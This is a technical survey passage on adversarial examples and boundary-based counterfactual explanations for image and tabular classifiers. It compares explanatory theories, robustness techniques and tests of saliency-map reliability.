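Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples arise because networks are linear enough for many tiny changes to add up, as in the example with 150,528 values. If so, a boundary map would show weights that the network really uses, although the effect would be spread across thousands of pixels. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, object that multi-step attacks succeed more often than single-step ones, which suggests that nonlinearity near the input matters. The 50 short directions also suggest this.

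The large number of pixels doesn't fully explain this either, because evidence for the correct class can also add up over them. If the linear example has no constant term, a margin of 10 means that the image agrees with the signs of the weights by only 0.0066 per value on average. If the agreement were 0.05, the margin would be 75, and the invisible change would no longer be enough to change the classification. We still need to explain why the weights match real images so poorly.

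*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) suggests that the boundary leans towards the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. Suppose one class lies at x₁ = 1 and the other at x₁ = −1, and x₂ is never more than 0.001 from zero. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ gets every case right, and its boundary is 1 away from the data. One that uses the sign of x₁ + 100x₂ also gets every case right, because x₂ can shift the total by at most 0.1. But its boundary is only about 0.01 away from (1, 0), and the shortest displacement to it is about (−0.0001, −0.01).

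The map for the second classifier would rank x₂ far above x₁. This ranking describes the boundary accurately, but x₂ has almost no effect on how the classifier sorts real data. If this account is right, a boundary map can rank a feature highest because it hardly varies in practice.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks rely on patterns that predict the class but are too faint or fragile for people to use. They altered training images so that a network assigned them to other classes, relabelled the images with those classes, and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the alterations must have carried information about the new classes.

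This is the best evidence that an invisible change can show something the network has learned about the data. The evidence applies less directly to the nearest boundary point, because the attacks in that experiment pushed images well into the other class, and a change that stops at the boundary may carry less information.

A more recent account attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Activating one concept then slightly activates others. If 100 concepts each overlap with a target concept by 0.1, activating each of them by 0.05 raises the target's activation by 0.5. An attack can activate this many concepts at once, but ordinary images rarely do.

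In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition. They interpret the relabelling experiment differently from Ilyas and colleagues, suggesting that the altered images contain interfering combinations of patterns that are useful in their own right.

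Their evidence from a full-sized image network is less direct. They could vary the robustness of a ResNet-18 but not its superposition, which they had to infer from how accurately a second network could break its activity down into separate concepts. The breakdown was more accurate for robust versions, as the account predicts. In the last stage, attacked images activated 351 concepts on average, compared with 126 for ordinary images.

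*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial task in which the true class can be worked out after any change to the input. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because every change that altered the predicted class also altered the true class. Attacks succeeded when the network had fewer dimensions, so whether this kind of search finds genuine counterfactuals or mistakes depends on the network.

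They also derived the best possible attack and found that real attacks pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This result is less informative than it seems because, in their linear network, the derived attack follows the gradient of the margin, which is the shortest route to the decision boundary whether or not concepts overlap.

With real images, the overlap between classes predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes that were neither its source nor its target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the network had to pass all its information through a two-dimensional bottleneck, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. The two-dimensional network classified only 58.7% of images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one, so few people would use it. However, increasing weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, raised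 the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 without an explicit bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, so other causes are possible.

If interference is responsible, a boundary map can highlight pixels that belong to unrelated concepts. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship. The pixels changed by the attack affect the decision, but they may not be evidence for a car in any normal photograph.

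Salvatore and colleagues propose the dimension mismatch hypothesis, which says that each class takes up far too much of the input space. They consider the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a given class with a probability above 90%. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they estimate that this set varies in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one class vary in only about 10. Because the set extends in nearly every direction, it will pass close to almost any input.

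They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. With 3,072 dimensions, they report that the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one that has them all. In 18 real networks, greater robustness went with fewer dimensions and a greater distance from random points.

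The experiment offers weaker support than the correlation suggests, because the two measurements aren't independent. Salvatore and colleagues sample a class by starting from random noise, which varies in every dimension, and adjusting it until the network is 90% confident. If a slight adjustment is enough, the samples stay close to random noise and so have a high estimated dimension. A short distance would therefore produce a high dimension automatically.

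The ellipsoid model also fails to explain how short the distances are. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but for the ordinary network, 98 of the 100 images had a boundary within 0.25. Reaching 90% confidence takes a larger change than reaching the boundary, but that is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

If this hypothesis is right, the nearest input classified as B is usually one of a vast number that look nothing like a B, so the map shows little about what distinguishes the class. There are some exceptions in the most robust networks. In one such network, the sets for horses, dogs and deer had between 80 and 140 dimensions, and inputs sampled from them were recognisable as those animals.

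These accounts can all be partly right, and the same map could mix predictive patterns with interference in unknown proportions.

### Whether an invisible change explains anything

Wachter and colleagues recognised that counterfactuals resemble adversarial examples, and they attributed the difference largely to the distance measure. Attacks tend to make small changes to many variables. Wachter and colleagues prefer an ℓ1 distance that divides each feature's change by its typical spread, so that a counterfactual alters only a few features. This works well for a table with a dozen columns. In the image example, however, reaching the boundary under ℓ1 takes a total change of 1,000, which means moving at least 1,000 of the 150,528 values from one extreme to the other. The result would be scattered visible specks that are no more informative than the invisible pattern.

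Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and Explanation*, accept that finding a counterfactual explanation and finding an adversarial example are formally equivalent problems, but argue that the results differ in meaning. A customer understands "if your income had been higher", but nobody understands a slight darkening of 75,000 pixel values. They conclude that explaining deep networks will require ways to interpret the representations inside them. This will probably be hard because the internal concepts overlap, which is known as superposition.

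An explanation can also be useless even when its features are meaningful. An applicant might reach the decision boundary of a loan model with 1,000 named columns by changing every column by a trivial amount. Each change would be easy to understand, but a list of 1,000 tiny changes wouldn't help the applicant.

Freiesleben (2022), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes the two by their relation to the true label and by how close each must stay to the original input. He calls an input "adversarial" only if the classifier gets it wrong, while a counterfactual explanation can be classified correctly or incorrectly. This is the clearest way to use the terms, and it fits the artificial task, where genuine counterfactuals could be told from mistakes by whether the true class had changed. It is harder to apply to a loan application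 that nobody has submitted, since there may be no true answer to compare with the model's.

The distinction also doesn't determine which changes are informative. Suppose a network classifies a picture of a truck as a car, and an invisible change to the picture corrects the classification. The changed picture isn't adversarial in Freiesleben's sense, because it is classified correctly, but a person can't learn from the change what makes something a truck.

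Even if such a map is useless to a person, it is faithful to the model in a narrow sense, because a single query can confirm that the displacement changes the class. But the map doesn't necessarily show what the original decision depends on. In the tilted-boundary example, the map ranks x₂ first, but fixing x₂ at zero would leave every real classification unchanged. When there are dozens of perpendicular changes of similar length, a map of only one of them also shows only part of the nearby boundary.

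Whether the smallest change is useful depends on who is asking. An invisible change gives a birdwatcher or a loan applicant nothing to act on, but a developer can learn from it that the network responds to patterns no person would use. If the developer only wants to know how fragile a decision is, the size of the change is more useful than the saliency map.

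## Making the nearest change recognisable to people

The smallest change that gives a photograph a different classification is usually an invisible pattern. An analyst can get a recognisable change by altering the model, the measure of distance, or the set of images the search may return. Altering the model moves the decision boundary. The other two options leave the boundary in place and select a different point on or beyond it, usually farther from the input.

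### Gradients that resemble the image

The gradient maps of robust models often show shapes from the photograph, while those of ordinary models look like noise. In 2019, Etmann and colleagues proposed a reason: as the boundary moves away from an image, the gradient points more nearly along the image itself. They measure this with the alignment,

alignment = |x · g| / ‖g‖

where x is the input, written as a list of pixel values, and g is the gradient map.

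In a linear two-class model with no constant term, the margin equals x · g, where g is its gradient, so the gradient's alignment with the input equals the distance to the boundary. In the two-feature example, where A = 4x₁ + x₂, B = x₁ + 5x₂ and the input is (6, 2), the gradient is (3, −4) and the alignment is |18 − 8|/5 = 2. For an input of fixed length, this distance can grow only if the gradient turns towards the input's direction or the opposite direction.

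This equality fails when the margin has a constant term. If we measure both features from (6, 2), the input becomes (0, 0) and the margin becomes 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 10. The boundary is still 2 away, but the alignment is zero. Alignment therefore depends on how the pixels are coded, as Etmann and colleagues acknowledge.

Alignment also depends on which score we differentiate. The gradient of A's score alone, (4, 1), points within 5 degrees of the input (6, 2) and has an alignment of 6.31, so a map can look very much like its input even when the boundary is close.

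For ReLU networks, Etmann and colleagues split the margin into x · g and a remainder, β, which comes from the network's constant terms. This gives an upper bound on the linearised distance:

linearised distance ≤ alignment + ‖x‖ · ‖u − v‖ + |β| / ‖margin's gradient‖

The alignment here uses the predicted class's score. The vectors u and v are the gradients of that score and of the margin, both scaled to length 1. If the distance is large, at least one term on the right-hand side must be large, but that term needn't be the alignment.

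They tested the idea on 16 digit-classification networks and seven versions of an ImageNet ResNet-50, penalising large gradients during training. On ImageNet, the models with a greater median distance to the decision boundary also had greater median alignment. On digits, the alignment levelled off once the median distance reached about 2.4.

Within a single ImageNet model, however, images with more distant boundaries had no visibly higher alignment. The median of the signed x · g, with g scaled to length 1, was also close to zero. The alignment therefore rose because the values spread out in both directions, with the gradient pointing partly towards some images and partly away from others. The result helps explain why robust models have clearer maps on average, but a clear map of one photograph is poor evidence that its boundary is far away.

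### How robust training changes the map

Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, derive another effect of adversarial training. Suppose an attack can change each pixel by at most ε. To a first approximation, the worst attack raises the training loss by

ε × (sum of the absolute values of the loss's gradient)

For small ε, training against such attacks therefore works roughly like an ℓ1 penalty on the gradient, which favours maps with a few large entries. If the attack limit is on the ℓ2 size of the change within each patch, the penalty favours maps in which whole patches stand out. The cleaner map is accurate for the retrained network, but it doesn't describe a network trained in the ordinary way.

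Another explanation uses the data manifold, the small part of the input space that realistic images occupy. We can split a gradient into a part along the manifold and a part pointing off it. If steps off the manifold barely change the scores, the off-manifold part must be small. The gradient is then close to a change from one realistic image to another, so a person has some chance of recognising the change.

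In the tilted-boundary example, the classes lie at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1, and x₂ barely varies. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + 100x₂ has gradient (1, 100), which points almost entirely along x₂. Adversarial training that lets x₂ move by 0.1 would expose errors and force the weight on x₂ down. With that weight at 0.1, the classifier would still get every real case right, but its saliency map would rank x₁ first.

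By contrast, an attack along the manifold that changes x₁ by more than 1 leaves the input closer to the other class than to its own. Training the classifier to ignore that change penalises it for using a real difference between the classes, which may be one reason robust models lose accuracy.

### Networks whose score is a distance

*On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) uses networks whose score gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. A network is 1-Lipschitz if changing the input by some length never changes the score by more than that length. If the sign of the score f(x) separates two classes, the boundary is therefore at least |f(x)| away from x. For example, if the score is 0.5, no change shorter than 0.5 alters the class.

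This limit alone doesn't produce a good classifier, since a score of zero everywhere also satisfies it. Serrurier and colleagues therefore train the network to minimise

(average score of class −1) − (average score of class +1) + λ · average of max(0, M − y·f(x))

where y is the true class, +1 or −1, and M is the score that each example should reach on its own side. The first two terms push the classes' average scores as far apart as the 1-Lipschitz limit allows. Minimising the whole expression is equivalent to solving an optimal-transport problem, which matches examples of one class with examples of the other at the lowest total distance.

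In the tilted-boundary example, the score x₁ + 100x₂ exceeds the limit, so the network would have to divide it by about 100, which would leave the class averages only 0.02 apart. Using x₁ alone puts them 2 apart, so training strongly favours the sensible boundary.

Serrurier and colleagues prove two properties of the ideal solution. The gradient at an input lies along the line to its transport partner, the example of the other class that the matching assigns to it. And if the two classes are at least ε apart and M is less than 2ε, the nearest boundary point is

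x − f(x)∇f(x)

The gradient has length 1, so the boundary distance is exactly |f(x)|. The gradient map, the normal vector and the displacement then lie along one line, so the analyst does not have to search for the nearest boundary point. Serrurier and colleagues argue that a change in this direction is a counterfactual explanation, because it follows the overall route from one class to the other instead of exploiting local noise.

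A trained network only approximates the ideal solution, though, and the matching uses distances between pixel values. A straight line from one photograph to another passes through cross-fades of the two, so the transport path doesn't guarantee a realistic picture. The published examples of changed images were also made by multiplying the step by more than 1, so they show inputs beyond the predicted boundary point.

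The network's accuracy fell further below an ordinary network's on harder tasks. It reached 96% on cats and dogs, compared with 98% for the ordinary network. On ImageNet it reached 67%, compared with 75%, and doubling the number of parameters raised its accuracy to 70%. Training took three to six times as long.

The benefit to the maps also varied. One test replaced groups of pixels with noise and measured how well the gradient map predicted the fall in the score. The correlation was 0.240 on ImageNet, compared with 0.004 for an ordinary network, but only 0.091 on cats and dogs, compared with 0.080. The ImageNet maps also matched the regions people had marked as important more closely than the maps from over 100 other networks did. But Serrurier and colleagues found the changed images less clear on ImageNet, perhaps because it is hard to define a transport path between every pair of 1,000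 classes.

### Training on counterfactuals

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate counterfactuals while the network is learning and correct the network when they look wrong. In each round, the procedure:

1. picks some training inputs and draws a target class B for each;
2. searches for counterfactuals by gradient descent, keeping some unfinished ones from along the way;
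3. draws a real example of B to compare with each finished counterfactual;
4. updates the network to reduce a combined loss.

The combined loss is

classification loss + λ₁ · (S_B at the counterfactual − S_B at the real example) + λ₂ · adversarial loss + λ₃ · penalty on large scores

where S_B is the score of class B. The second term lowers B's score for the counterfactual and raises it for the real example, so inputs that merely fool the network become harder to reach. The adversarial loss uses the unfinished counterfactuals in which no feature has changed by more than a set amount, and trains the network to keep their original class.

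The procedure can also protect features that a person can't change, such as age. It copies the counterfactual's age into the real example before comparing them, so the network learns to tell the two apart by other features. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about the data, this makes linear classifiers relatively less sensitive to the protected feature.

They compared a small network with and without the procedure on nine data sets. With the procedure, the average ℓ1 distance from a counterfactual to real examples of the target class was about 16% lower overall. It was 59% lower on a synthetic set of concentric circles but didn't change significantly on two others. On handwritten digits, the only images they tried, it was 6% lower, and a second measure of plausibility was too uncertain to show any effect.

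With some features protected, the change needed to reach the other class shrank by 18% on average, but it grew by 18% for credit-card defaults and 35% for digits. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that small adversarial changes were enough to switch the ordinary digit network's classification, so plausible changes had to be larger. A successful remedy should produce this increase. They also report better adversarial robustness throughout.

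These results are encouraging for tabular data, but digits are a weak test of whether they would hold for photographs. The main experiments also don't show that the nearest boundary point became plausible, because they used a search that favours inputs consistent with what the model has learned.

### Penalising change inside the network

An analyst who can't retrain the model can change the distance instead. In 2021, Elliott, Law and Russell, in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, suggested that adversarial changes work partly because a network's layers amplify them. Their search penalises that amplification. It looks for a changed image x′ that minimises

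(m(x′) − T)² + λ′ · Σ ‖h_l(x′) − h_l(x)‖² + λ‖x′ − x‖²

where m is the predicted class's score minus the highest other score, T is a target below zero, and h_l is the output of layer l. The middle term sums the changes over a chosen set of layers. For ImageNet, they set T to −2, λ′ to 10,000 and λ to 1. Because T is negative, the search aims for a point beyond the boundary.

The tilted classifier shows what the middle term does. Suppose a hidden layer computes x₁ and 100x₂ separately, then adds them. The shortest ℓ2 displacement from (1, 0) to the boundary is almost entirely in x₂. If we add the squared change in the hidden layer to the squared ℓ2 distance, the best displacement becomes about (−0.33, −0.007). The hidden layer multiplies x₂ by 100, so the added term penalises changes in x₂ far more than changes in x₁. The map therefore ranks x₁ first, even though the classifier and its boundary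 haven't changed.

Elliott and colleagues make a saliency map by averaging the squared change over the colour channels at each pixel and blurring the result. They tested the maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by drawing a box around the largest highlighted region. They counted a box as an error if its overlap with the true box was below 0.5.

| Method | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| Search without the internal penalty | 0.46 |
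| Search with the internal penalty | 0.43 |
| The same, multiplied by the gradient | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.44 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.48 |

The improvement is modest, and the comparison favours the new method because the researchers used half of these photographs to choose which layers to penalise. On a separate test of whether a map's peak falls on the right object, the internal penalty raised the success rate from 81.2% to 85.1%, below the best method's 88.0%.

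The changed pictures still look identical to the originals. The penalty helps the map fall on the butterfly instead of the flowers around it, but it doesn't show what the butterfly would have to look like to belong to another class.

### One change for many images

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, a 2020 paper, look for a single change p that works on many images. They maximise the average probability of a target class,

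average over images I of P(target class | I + p), with ‖p‖₂ ≤ 10

until it reaches 0.8. The images are 256 random ImageNet photographs, plus a "seed" photograph whose gradient gets extra weight. A second stage finds the regions of p that most excite the network's later layers, multiplies those regions by five and removes the rest. The procedure alternates between the two stages.

Averaging over many photographs tends to cancel the peculiarities of each one and reinforce the patterns that suggest the target class in all of them. For ordinary, non-robust networks, the results include recognisable shapes of nails and centipedes, even though the photographs didn't include the target class. Jalwana and colleagues argue that this weakens the claim that such networks use different visual features from people.

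The pictures suggest that an ordinary network has learned something about shape, alongside any fragile features it uses. But the evidence is mainly examples, and the second stage selects strong, compact patterns. The change also shows what the network associates with centipedes in general, whereas a boundary map concerns what would make it classify one particular photograph as a centipede.

### Searching only among plausible images

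The third remedy uses a generator, a network that has learned to produce realistic images. In the simplest version, the generator G turns a short code z into an image, and the search minimises

loss(f(G(z)), B) + λ · d(G(z), x)

over codes instead of pixels. Here f is the classifier and the loss is small when f assigns the image to class B. Every candidate is then something the generator can draw.

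Recent systems mostly use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Adding noise to a candidate and then removing it with the model erases many faint adversarial patterns. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, present a system called CECAS that works in four steps:

1. Add noise to the current image, remove it with the diffusion model, and pass the result to the classifier. Use the gradient to move the image towards the target class, and repeat.
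2. During this search, penalise changes to "spurious" factors, which accompany the class without determining it. A separate network estimates these factors from the classifier's internal features.
3. Run a second search with an ℓ1 penalty, and mark the areas where it changes the image most.
4. Restore the original pixels outside those areas, using the diffusion model to blend the edges.

The table compares CECAS with two earlier diffusion methods on celebrity portraits. The ACE in the table is unrelated to the search of the same name by Guerrero and Rojas. The flip rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes. Perceptual difference estimates how different the original and changed pictures look, and the realism score compares the changed pictures as a group with real ones. Lower is better for both.

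| Task | Method | Flip rate | Perceptual difference | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | DiME | 90.00% | 0.169 | 15.8 |
| | ACE | 77.50% | 0.035 | 5.9 |
| | CECAS | 97.85% | 0.033 | 3.9 |
| Age | DiME | 94.55% | 0.169 | 17.8 |
| | ACE | 63.45% | 0.045 | 9.7 |
| | CECAS | 96.15% | 0.047 | 5.6 |

CECAS changes the class more often than ACE, and its pictures are about as close to the originals. On three pairs of ImageNet classes, it changed the class 83% to 100% of the time, against 77% to 80% for ACE. These rates are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests small test sets.

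The penalty on spurious factors is harder to defend as a way of explaining a classifier. When Qiao and colleagues strengthened it, the flip rate fell steadily, and they infer that many of the earlier flips relied on shortcuts. If so, the classifier relies on those shortcuts too, and an explanation that avoids them hides part of how it decides. In one example, ACE makes some women look older by darkening their chins. Qiao and colleagues treat this as an artefact of the link between age and beards in men, but it may equally reveal that the classifier uses dark chins as a sign of age, which an auditor would want to know.

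A generator can also add details that the classifier doesn't use. In the three-feature example, x₃ measures how dark a bird's wings are and has no effect on the choice between A and B. If most real birds of class B have dark wings, a generator that draws a typical B will darken them too. A map of the difference between the original and generated pictures would then highlight the wings even though they don't affect the decision, and this is easier to overlook when the generated picture is more realistic.

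### A worked case: diabetic eye disease

In the 2022 paper *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues avoid generators for a related reason. They warn that the patterns a generator has learned can hide undesirable behaviour in the classifier. Their classifiers detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. A robust model gave clearer explanations than an ordinary one but missed too much disease for clinical use, so they averaged the two models' predicted probabilities.

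They measured accuracy on two collections of photographs, and again on the first collection after an attack with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.1. On 41 other photographs with marked lesions, they measured how much the maps overlapped the lesions. The last column uses Integrated Gradients.

| Model | Accuracy, first collection | Accuracy, second collection | Accuracy under attack | Overlap with lesions |
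|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 89.5% | 15.2% | 0.08 |
| Robust | 78.4% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 0.14 |
| Combined | 89.7% | 87.9% | 19.4% | 0.14 |

The combined model is nearly as accurate as the ordinary model, and its saliency maps overlap with lesions as much as the robust model's do. An overlap of 0.14 is still low, but the improvement also appeared with another saliency method and with maps of counterfactual changes.

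Boreiko and colleagues made the counterfactuals by fixing the length of the change and maximising the probability of the chosen class. Making a diseased eye look healthy smoothed out the main lesions but did not alter an irrelevant artefact near the optic nerve, which suggests that the model had learned real signs of disease. However, the search sometimes covered a lesion with an artificial blood vessel. Explanations of healthy eyes were also less satisfying, since it is hard to highlight the absence of a lesion.

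These pictures show changes larger than the nearest one. An attack limited to changes of length 0.1 reduced the combined model's accuracy from 89.7% to 19.4%, so a change that small was enough to turn a correct answer into a wrong one for about 70% of the photographs. Spread evenly over the image, it is less than a tenth of a grey level per pixel value. The changes in the ℓ2 counterfactuals could be up to 6 long, which is 60 times the attack's limit. Combining the models made large changes towards the other class recognisable, but for most photographs the nearest change was still too small to see.

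Deploying the combined model avoids explaining one model with another's map, but its decision and its map may still come mostly from different halves. Suppose the ordinary model gives disease a probability of 0.99 and the robust one gives 0.30. The average is 0.645, so the combined model predicts disease because of the ordinary half. That half's probability is almost flat, so its gradient may be tiny, and the map may mostly reflect the robust half, which alone would predict "healthy".

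A counterfactual with a very high average probability is more reassuring, because an average of 0.99 requires at least 0.98 from each model. Even then, the visible repair of the lesions may change only the robust model's prediction, while a faint pattern hidden in the same picture changes the ordinary model's. To check, an analyst can compute the counterfactual from the robust model alone and run the ordinary model on it. If the ordinary model's prediction also changes, the visible repair is probably enough to change both predictions.

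## Testing whether a boundary explanation is right

Anyone who presents a boundary explanation claims that a certain point is the nearest one with a different class, and that the map made from it shows what matters to the decision. A reviewer should first test whether the point is the nearest, because a map made from the wrong point isn't worth testing further.

### Is there a closer point?

The easiest check is to run the classifier on the returned point and on another slightly beyond it. If both get the same class as the original input, the search failed. This happened in more than a quarter of the searches that Wang, Fredrikson and Datta ran on a standard ImageNet network. For images, the reviewer should repeat the check after rounding the pixels to whole grey levels, since rounding can undo a very small change.

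The next step is to classify a few dozen points along the straight line from the input to the returned point. If the class changes before the returned point, a closer boundary point exists.

The reviewer should then run a second search that works differently, such as a penalty method after DeepFool. In the ReLU example, the second search would find a change of length 2.24, shorter than DeepFool's 2.56. Two searches can also find changes of nearly the same length and still produce different maps. If the boundary is flat, a path only 1.5% longer than the shortest one points 10 degrees away from it.

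Neighbouring inputs provide another check. If two inputs of the same class are 0.1 apart, their distances to the boundary can differ by at most 0.1, because either input can reach the boundary by moving to the other and then following the other's shortest path. So if a search gives 2.0 for one input and 2.5 for the other, the second figure is at least 0.4 too high.

Even if the distance passes all these checks, it is still an upper bound, and a lower bound requires a verifier.

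### Does the map stay the same?

The reviewer should restart the search from several random points and compare the resulting distances to the boundary and saliency maps. If the distances vary, the search is unreliable and needs more restarts. If the distances agree but the maps differ, several boundary points are about equally close, and no single map is a complete explanation.

Small changes to the input can reveal the same problem. Suppose a classifier chooses class A when both features, x₁ and x₂, are below 10. At (5, 5.1), the nearest boundary point is (5, 10), so the displacement is entirely in x₂. At (5.1, 5), it is entirely in x₁. The two inputs are only 0.14 apart and both are 4.9 from the boundary, but their maps highlight entirely different features. Both maps are correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude from either one that the classifier relies on a single feature.

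### Estimating uncertainty from the shape of the boundary

Restarting the search for every input takes a lot of computation. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2024) proposes GPEC, a method that estimates in advance where explanations are likely to be unstable. It works with any classifier and any explanation method that gives each feature a number.

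GPEC uses a Gaussian process, the kind of statistical model that the ACE search fits to a classifier's labels. Here it predicts an explanation from the explanations of other inputs. The model needs a kernel, a function that says how similar the explanations of two inputs should be. A standard kernel depends only on the straight-line distance between the inputs. GPEC's kernel also takes account of the boundary near them:

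1. Sample points on the decision boundary.
2. For each pair of boundary points m and m′, estimate d, the length of the shortest route between them that stays on the boundary. Their similarity is exp(−λd).
3. For two inputs x and x′, average these similarities over all the pairs. Give m more weight the closer it is to x, using exp(−ρ‖x − m‖²), and weight m′ by its closeness to x′ in the same way.

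The constants λ and ρ control how quickly similarity and weight fall with distance.

On a flat boundary, d is the straight-line distance. Bends make the route along the boundary longer, which reduces the similarity. In the ReLU example, the boundary runs from (0, 0) to a corner at (4, 3), then straight up to (4, 8). This route has length 10, compared with 8.94 for the straight line. With λ = 0.1, the bend lowers the similarity from 0.41 to 0.37.

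The uncertainty of one feature's value at a new input x* is the variance of the Gaussian process there:

V = k(x*, x*) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

Here k(x*, x*) is the similarity of x* to itself, the vector k holds the similarities of x* to the inputs already explained, K holds those inputs' similarities to one another, and σ² is the random variation of the explanation method. If only one input has been explained, and we scale the kernel so that every input has a similarity of 1 to itself, then V = 1 − k²/(1 + σ²). Without random variation, a similarity of 0.9 gives an uncertainty of 0.19, and a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.75.

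Hill and colleagues prove that bending a flat piece of the boundary lowers the kernel's similarity, although they state the opposite in their abstract. The theorem compares a boundary with a bent version of itself, so it doesn't rank two ReLU networks whose boundaries have different numbers of corners.

To test GPEC, Hill and colleagues trained classifiers with increasing regularisation, which should simplify the boundary and so reduce the uncertainty. They used decision-tree models for tabular data and neural networks for images. The table compares GPEC with BayesLIME, a version of LIME that estimates its own fitting error. Each cell gives the average uncertainty without regularisation, then with the strongest regularisation. The two methods use different scales, so only the trends are comparable.

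| Data | GPEC | BayesLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Census | 1.573 → 1.158 | 0.097 → 0.095 |
| Online shoppers | 0.209 → 0.092 | 0.098 → 0.093 |
| German credit | 2.665 → 0.250 | 0.085 → 0.045 |
| Digits | 0.236 → 0.078 | 2.452 → 0.737 |
| Clothing | 0.378 → 0.063 | 2.605 → 0.666 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.029 → 0.028 | not run |

GPEC responds much more strongly than BayesLIME on tabular data. On digits, however, BayesLIME falls by 70% and GPEC by 67%, so tracking the boundary gave no advantage. GPEC hardly changes on CIFAR-10, perhaps because its boundary samples are too sparse in 3,072 dimensions or because the regularisation had little effect on the boundary.

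GPEC gave the highest uncertainty in the middle of an artificial boundary that oscillates rapidly there, while the other methods missed the pattern. Once trained, GPEC is also fast, taking 0.11 seconds for 100 census rows compared with 91 seconds for BayesLIME. The 0.11 seconds excludes the time needed to sample the boundary.

These tests show that GPEC can detect a complicated boundary, but not that its uncertainty predicts errors in explanations. The formula for V doesn't contain the explanations themselves, so two methods with the same random variation at a given input get the same uncertainty, even if one produces a correct map and the other doesn't. GPEC is useful for deciding which inputs need more restarts, but low uncertainty doesn't show that a map is correct.

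### Does the map depend on the right things?

A map should change when the model changes and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. Researchers developed three tests of these properties for ordinary saliency maps, and all three can be adapted to boundary maps.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random values, one layer at a time, starting from the output. Gradient maps changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant, hardly changed when the later layers became random, so they mostly showed the edges in the picture. The researchers also retrained the network on shuffled labels and compared the maps in the same way.

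For a boundary map, the reviewer repeats the search on the randomised network. The map fails the test if the new search still outlines the same object. This test matters most for methods that use a generator or heavy blurring, since either can produce a plausible picture whatever the classifier does. A randomised network may assign almost every image to one class, so a failed search doesn't necessarily mean the method is flawed.

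An explanation can pass this test and still be wrong. In the two-feature example, the gradient of A's score, (4, 1), would change with the weights, but it is still the wrong answer to "why A and not B?".

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, added a constant to every input and adjusted the network so that its outputs stayed the same. Some saliency maps changed anyway. Suppose we add 10 to both features in the two-feature example, so that the input becomes (16, 12) and the margin becomes 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 10. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives attributions of 18 and −8 before the shift, and 48 and −48 after it. Using the nearest boundary point as the baseline gives 3.6 and 6.4 in both cases, because that point moves with the input. If a boundary map does change under this test, the likely cause is a search that still enforces the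 old limits on pixel values.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that changes too small to notice can rearrange an image's saliency map without changing the predicted class. This worked against several methods, including gradient maps and Integrated Gradients. A reviewer can test a boundary map the same way, by looking for a nearby input of the same class whose map is as different as possible. This is slow because every candidate needs its own boundary search, so random neighbours are a sensible start. Random neighbours aren't enough if the person who supplies the input might benefit from a misleading explanation, because a deliberate manipulation can be very hard to find by chance.

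### Models with a planted shortcut

Nobody knows what the correct saliency map looks like for an ordinary network. Researchers can still test an explanation by planting a shortcut, an irrelevant feature that predicts the class in the training data. If the network learns to use the shortcut, an accurate explanation should highlight it.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained such networks to compare ways of correcting them. One of their data sets, Squares, would work well for testing boundary maps, though they didn't test any themselves. Each picture contains a small red square, and the picture's class depends on whether the square is dark or bright. In one version, 98% of the dark squares have a bright background and 98% of the bright squares have a dark one.

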